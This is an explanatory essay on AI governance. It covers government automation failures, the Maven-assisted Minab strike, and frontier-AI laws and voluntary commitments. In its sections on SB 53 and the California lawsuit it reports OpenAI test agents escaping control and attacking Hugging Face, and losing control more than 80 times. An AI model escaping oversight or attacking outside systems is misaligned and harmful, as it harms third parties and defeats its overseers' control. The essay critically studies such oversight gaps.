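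*Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. More than 70% used AI, but only 18% thought that their governments used it effectively. These figures do not measure how much officials delegate to AI, since an official who drafts a letter with a chatbot still decides whether to send it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is among the best-documented cases of a government giving a program too much authority. The welfare agency had long checked the income people reported against tax records. Staff investigated the discrepancies and handled about 20,000 cases a year. In 2016 the agency automated most of this work and was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week.

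Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The program's central error was to spread that total evenly across the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six months. The program would assume an income of A$1,000 in every two-week period, including those in which the student had correctly reported earning nothing, and then calculate a debt.

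The agency asked people to prove the program wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, or never saw the letter, the agency used the average and demanded the money.

In November 2019 the government conceded in a court case that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. It later agreed to repay or cancel about A$1.7 billion in debts, affecting more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

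No rival pushed Australia into this, so l in the rule was close to zero. But the government expected large savings, and welfare recipients bore most of the harm. The state paid a large bill years later, with money from taxpayers rather than from the officials and ministers responsible.

A national AI law might not have applied to Robodebt, which calculated averages by a fixed formula. The EU's AI Act generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so if Australia had copied the Act, the government could have argued that Robodebt was not AI. A law covering all automated decisions would have avoided this argument.

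The law already prohibited what the scheme did. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017 a tribunal rejected a series of debts that relied on averaging, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the issue until 2019. Another prohibition would probably have changed little. An independent authority would have had a much better chance of stopping the scheme if it could demand a test on a few hundred old cases and suspend the scheme if it failed.

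Robodebt also counts against the idea that obedient AI is enough, because the program did what its designers wanted. It partly supports Jedlička, since lawyers, journalists and claimants ended the scheme, but only after about three years of automated letters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands ranks fifth in the Global Index on Responsible AI, and its courts and newspapers are independent. Yet its tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly during the 2010s.

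From 2013 the authority scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, using a program that learned from past cases. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International later found that the program did not show them why an application had scored highly. Without that information, an official will find it hard to decide that a high score is wrong.

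Many parents had to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority for unlawfully using data on nationality.

The EU's AI Act would probably have covered this program, because it learned from data and helped officials decide who could keep a benefit. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would have required checks for bias, information that officials could understand, and an assessment of the effect on people's rights. Meeting these requirements might well have exposed the use of nationality before the program harmed anyone.

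Legal safeguards for AI would not have ended the demands for full repayment. The demands came from a harsh interpretation of the benefits law, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until 2019. A fairer program would have selected different parents, who would have faced the same demands. An AI law could therefore have prevented much of the discrimination, but probably not the whole scandal.

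### Albania's AI minister and American risk scores

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a program called Diella would become the minister for public procurement. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts and make them free of corruption. Diella had begun earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website, helping people get documents.

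The legal change was much smaller than the announcement suggested. Albania's constitution does not provide for a program to be a minister, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it. Choosing the winner of a contract, ranking the bids for an official and checking whether bidders have sent the right forms involve very different amounts of authority, and a ministerial title does not show which of these a program is allowed to do.

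Even a copy of the EU's AI Act might have had little effect here, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes benefits, hiring and policing, but not public procurement in general. Ordinary procurement law would be more useful than the Act if it required a named official to sign each award, gave losing bidders the reasons and let them appeal. If a program decides who wins contracts, a bidder could also bribe whoever writes the program's instructions.

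American immigration agencies have publicized their AI systems less. ICTworks reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a "Hurricane Score" to predict whether immigrants will comply with supervision, and has not published a study showing that the score works. The agency that handles visas and citizenship uses a program called ARGOS to look for fraud, and acknowledges that it has known weaknesses, including bias in the data. The agencies began using both systems while the rules for governing them were still in draft.

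An officer may ignore a score, but if officers nearly always follow it, the score has most of the authority of a decision without the right of appeal that normally comes with one. Agencies could track and publish how often officers depart from the score and how often they turn out to be right when they do.

These cases came to light partly because US agencies have to publish lists of the AI they use. Disclosure let outsiders criticise the agencies but did not stop them from starting too soon. A law requiring agencies to test AI and publish the results before using it would have applied in time, provided it did not exempt immigration enforcement.

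### A crash that people could undo

Financial markets handed much of their trading to software long before the current AI boom. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sale took place while investors were nervous, and other trading programs reacted to one another's orders. Stocks lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

The Flash Crash, as traders call it, did much less damage than that figure suggests. An automatic safeguard paused trading in the most affected futures contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. Share prices regained most of their losses within the hour, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades that had been made at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly.

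None of this required an AI law, because financial regulators already knew the market and had power over every exchange. They did not have to understand each trading program, since a pause in trading works whatever caused prices to fall. The EU's AI Act would not help much, because its list of critical infrastructure includes electricity, water and road traffic but not share trading.

Hendrycks and co-authors worry about a "flash war", in which automated defences react to each other so quickly that a false alarm could cause a real attack before anyone had time to investigate. They cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Unlike stock traders, rival armies have no shared exchange that could pause the fighting, and nobody can cancel a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

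### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence and other data, to help choose targets. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes.

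O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. If 50 analysts had shared the checking and each worked 12 hours that first day, they would have had 36 minutes per target, compared with six hours if there had been 100 targets. Planners may, however, have examined many of the targets before the war.

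One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing mostly children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The evidence fairly consistently points to outdated intelligence as the basic error. Just Security reports that a preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that military intelligence had an outdated classification of the site. Satellite images showed that the school had gained new walls and its own entrance. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the strike's planners because the military's computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*,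 which cites the Los Angeles Times. Three sources also told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

AI's role in the error is much less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably a common human mistake. They said Anthropic's model Claude, which worked with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Semafor's sources also attributed the error to people.

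Later reports gave AI a larger role. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review named reliance on Maven as a cause of the strike, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. The headline overstates the review's finding by mentioning only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not reporting a finding of the inquiry.

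These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended the site because its data described a military building, and an officer with the same data would have had little reason to object, so the officer's approval would not have been an effective check. The full inquiry might show how long anyone spent on the target and whether Maven displayed the age of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that senators and other lawmakers demanded the inquiry's release in July. The Pentagon had not published it by late November.

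Outdated data can also lead to deaths without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used an outdated map and put the wrong building on the target list. In Minab, Maven may have sped up the process, leaving less time to find the old record, and perhaps created a false impression that the software had already checked it.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These often-quoted figures are of little help here because the system has probably changed since then, and because recognising a tank in a photograph is a different task from knowing that a building has become a school.

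### Would a law have saved the school?

No national AI law would have applied to the strike, and even comprehensive AI laws mostly exempt the military. But the law of armed conflict already requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. As with Robodebt, the main problem was probably not that the law allowed the error.

A more specific rule might have made a difference, such as one requiring the software to keep a building off the strike list until someone had compared it with a recent satellite image. Congress could require this check, or the Pentagon could adopt it without a new law. Existing Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that policy covers autonomous weapons, and Maven is a planning tool that leaves the decision to an officer.

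The fear of falling behind is a stronger motive for armies than for benefits agencies, because an army that takes three days to plan a strike may lose to one that takes ten minutes. But commanders can exaggerate the advantage of speed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory, and Iran was still fighting nine months later. If speed helps less than commanders expect, they could slow down without losing much, even if their enemies do not.

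*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government defended a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company in a lawsuit, partly on the grounds that the government had used Musk's AI model, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran. Once an army relies on a model, its government has a reason to protect the supplier from rules that other companies must follow.

### International rules on military AI

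No treaty in force deals specifically with military AI. The general law of armed conflict applies whatever weapon an army uses, and many states must also review the legality of new weapons before using them. Planning software such as Maven may escape this review if a government doesn't regard it as a weapon.

Since 2017, government experts have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The experts work by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia among those against, for a non-binding resolution calling for further talks on these weapons.

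Other agreements are voluntary. The United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported a set of principles on military AI, and neither the United States nor China was among them. In November 2024, the presidents of those two countries had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

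*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that each country insist that its enemies keep human control over their weapons. Even an enemy officer whom a country has no special reason to trust may hesitate to start a massacre or a nuclear war, as Petrov did, while a fully autonomous system might pursue its military goal without hesitation. Such an agreement would lower l in the rule for both sides, because each would lose less by keeping people in charge.

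Verifying human control over the decision to fire would be difficult. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a launcher looks the same whether an officer or a program gives the order. Even if inspectors saw an officer at the controls, they would need to know how long that officer has to decide and how often officers reject the software's recommendations. Armies keep such details secret, and a software update could change them the day after an inspection.

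## Whether laws and voluntary commitments hold the competition back

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have changed what frontier developers publish, but neither has yet led to a publicly known fine against one of them. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

### What developers did because of the laws

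Anthropic published a framework for complying with California's SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published one for California and the EU in May 2026. Most large developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta faced no penalty for refusing, because the code is voluntary.

There is little evidence that either law has delayed a frontier model. Europeans have waited for AI products mainly because of privacy and competition law, and no US law required OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The laws may have had effects that outsiders would not see, such as a company lawyer persuading engineers to finish a test before launch.

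### Whether OpenAI broke its own rules

OpenAI promised in its May 2026 framework to rate each new model from tier one to tier three on four dangers, including loss of control. SB 53 requires the company to follow this framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no such ratings for three releases between June and September: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

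OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and argued that the newer document only explains how its practices fit the law. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, which is what happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

If a court agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI would be fined at most $3 million for three violations. OpenAI could have avoided the alleged violations by promising less, since each company writes its own rules. Still, California's attorney general can now seek a fine for a missing rating, which before 2026 would have been only a broken promise.

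### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

SB 53 performed worse when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. State officials concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed an earlier, broader bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request may have been an attempt to repair the company's reputation, but a stricter law would also bind its rivals.

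California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company under older laws on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is the behaviour the racing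 models predict. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

The older law could also cost companies more than SB 53. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a judge decides what counts as a violation. California courts counted so many violations in Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing of surgical mesh that the company had to pay about $302 million. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, so a company's voluntary safety promises can become legally risky once customers rely on them.

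### The EU's first cases

The EU's AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and then sent both companies questions about the summer's break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

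By early December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The decision may slip to January, and these would be the first such cases under the AI Act (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

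The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover, so a company whose turnover has since tripled would pay at most 1% of its current turnover. An order to restrict a model could therefore matter much more than a fine.

Anyone can now file a complaint with the AI Office, and a company that builds products on someone else's model can report the developer for poor documentation or weak security, as 高 explains. Such a company may notice faults that a small team of officials would miss.

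### What is too early to judge

It is too early to know whether these laws will make developers more careful. New York's act takes effect in January 2027, South Korea is still in its grace period, and the EU's main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. The EU's rules for frontier models have been enforced for only four months. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

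SB 53 had a more modest aim that is easier to assess, which was to produce evidence for later laws. This evidence was meant to ease a dilemma described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026): governments that act early may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. SB 53 has a serious gap as a source of information for officials if it doesn't require a report when hundreds of AI agents attack another company.

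### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, so the commitments applied across borders in a way that American law does not.

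The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in the ten days or so before the Paris summit. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy by March 2025.

The other eight had missed the deadline, and the commitments imposed no penalty on them. xAI's document was only a draft. The company said it would finish the policy within three months but took six. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google denied this, and nobody had the power under the commitments to settle the dispute.

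The promise to stop development has proved even weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause training, and the Seoul commitments did not prevent it. A company that sets its own thresholds can also raise them when a model gets close to reaching them. SB 53 now makes part of the Seoul commitments enforceable for large developers.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of checks, among them reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

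The document had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
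| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance |

These steps could help. An auditor with full access might have asked OpenAI why nobody was watching its test agents closely. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a model in February and receive the audit in June without missing a deadline. The January standards are also internal, so one company's minimum may be lower than another's.

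A company that ignores the Accord faces no fine. The White House could criticise it or give government contracts to its rivals, though it may be reluctant to punish a company it regards as important in the race with China. Developers that did not sign the Accord, including every Chinese developer, have made no commitments under it.

Companies had a mixed record on an earlier set of pledges, made to the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52% overall but only 17% for protecting models from theft. The 17% figure probably understates what companies do, because a company may have good security that it does not describe in public.

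### Liability and insurance

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even if no regulator is watching. This incentive is limited because a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose a precaution costing $50 million would reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.9%. It would prevent $100 million of harm on average, so it is worth the money. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion. The precaution saves it only $20 million on average, so a developer that cares only about profit will skip it.

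Compulsory insurance could solve this problem. If the developer had to insure against the full $100 billion, the precaution would lower a fair premium from $1 billion to $900 million, so the developer would gain by taking it.

This works only if insurers are willing to sell the policy and can tell careful developers from careless ones, and at present neither is true. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, which is 0.3% of the loss in the example. Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims, but they have almost no history of AI catastrophes to use.

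Legislators have also been cautious about liability. California removed liability provisions while drafting SB 53, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. New EU product liability rules cover software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

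### Agreements between developers

Developers could also restrain one another. Felstead lists several ways, including sharing reports of accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety tests, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the group has published few details of how this works.

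Antitrust regulators are unlikely to object if companies warn each other about a dangerous fault. Sharing launch dates is riskier, because rivals could use them to avoid competing. An agreement to pause is riskier still. Under US antitrust law, a company can face criminal fines of up to $100 million, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Antitrust law also makes defection easier. A court will not enforce an illegal agreement, so the other developers could not sue one that broke an unlawful pause agreement. Felstead suggests that Congress could create protections for safety work, modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing.

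A good reason to keep such protections narrow is that six large companies could agree on a very expensive test, call it the industry standard, and make it hard for a start-up to win customers without it. A government official who approved each agreement could check for this and require the companies to keep their promises.

### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024, but in early 2026 the convention still lacked the ratifications it needs to enter into force. It would bind governments, but they could exempt national security activities and would have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. Even in force, the convention would impose no fines on a developer that cut its testing.

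The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance have wider membership but less power. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 scientists in February 2026 over US objections. The panel assesses evidence but does not cover military uses. The Dialogue brings governments together to talk, first in Geneva in July 2026 and next in New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a company or order a government to act.

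They could still matter if they make a treaty easier to reach. Scientific assessments helped governments agree in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, also penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting trade with them in those chemicals. Governments face no penalty for ignoring the UN panel.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Can it stop a release? | What a breach costs |
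|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU | Yes, within the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on large ones | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Companies whose conduct harms or misleads Californians | Possibly, through a court order | Up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up, and the cost of obeying court orders |
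| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Only if the company stops itself | Criticism |
| White House Accord | Six companies | No | Criticism, perhaps lost government contracts |
| Liability | Companies that cause provable harm | Rarely | Compensation, up to what the company can pay |
| Insurance | Companies that buy cover | Only if the company will not launch without cover | Higher premiums or loss of cover |
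| Agreements between developers | Companies that join | Only by agreement, with antitrust risks | Exclusion from the group |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments that ratify it | No | Criticism from other governments |
| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members | No | Nothing |

### Why vaccine makers could race without skipping trials

Drug companies also compete to be first, and the race for a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 was unusually intense. Pfizer and Moderna announced their main results a week apart. Yet Pfizer and its partner BioNTech ran a trial with about 44,000 people, and Moderna ran one with about 30,000.

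The US Food and Drug Administration would not authorise a Covid-19 vaccine without a large trial. It asked for at least 50% effectiveness and about two months of safety data on a typical volunteer. No company could win by skipping this work, because the rules applied to all of them. In September 2020, nine vaccine makers publicly promised not to seek approval early. They could trust one another's promises more easily than AI developers can, because a regulator would reject a vaccine without good data.

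Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before its large trial had begun. Competition was just as strong there, but the regulator accepted less evidence.

Liability explains little of this case, because US law protected COVID-19 vaccine makers from most lawsuits. It matters more for ordinary medicines. In 2007, for example, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over its painkiller Vioxx. Buyers also add pressure, since many hospitals and health insurers study trial results before they agree to use or pay for a drug.

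Almost no country requires AI to be approved before sale, and few buyers demand proof that a model is free of hidden dangers. Liability is weak where the harm could exceed a company's assets. There is also no agreed way to measure AI safety. A vaccine trial counts how many people fall ill in each group, whereas Anthropic says its tests often cannot settle whether a model is too dangerous.

Approval before sale would also come too late for some AI risks, because a model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. An unapproved vaccine does no harm in storage, and volunteers in a trial have agreed to take a risk, which Hugging Face had not. A regulator modelled on those for medicines would therefore need to check the developer's test environment long before anyone asked to sell the model.

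### The case against regulation

Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson and co-authors found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market became more concentrated because websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google. An expensive approval process for AI could also favor large companies. Exempting smaller companies, as California and New York partly do, reduces this risk, but legislators then have to choose between protecting competition and covering everyone who could cause a disaster.

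AI rules also go out of date quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models later. California's SB 53 was seven months old when the Hugging Face break-in exposed the gap in its definition of an incident. Legislators can plan for this. SB 53 calls for a yearly review of its main definitions from January 2027, though a review helps only if someone acts on it before the next accident. In the EU, the Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new statute.

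The hardest objection to answer is that companies may produce paperwork instead of safety. OpenAI could satisfy the Midas Project by adding four ratings to each safety report, but its models would be no safer if staff chose the ratings hastily. If rating the risk of losing control forced the company to investigate how its agents might escape, however, that investigation could prevent a break-in. An official who could only read the finished report, as in California, would find it hard to tell whether the company had investigated.
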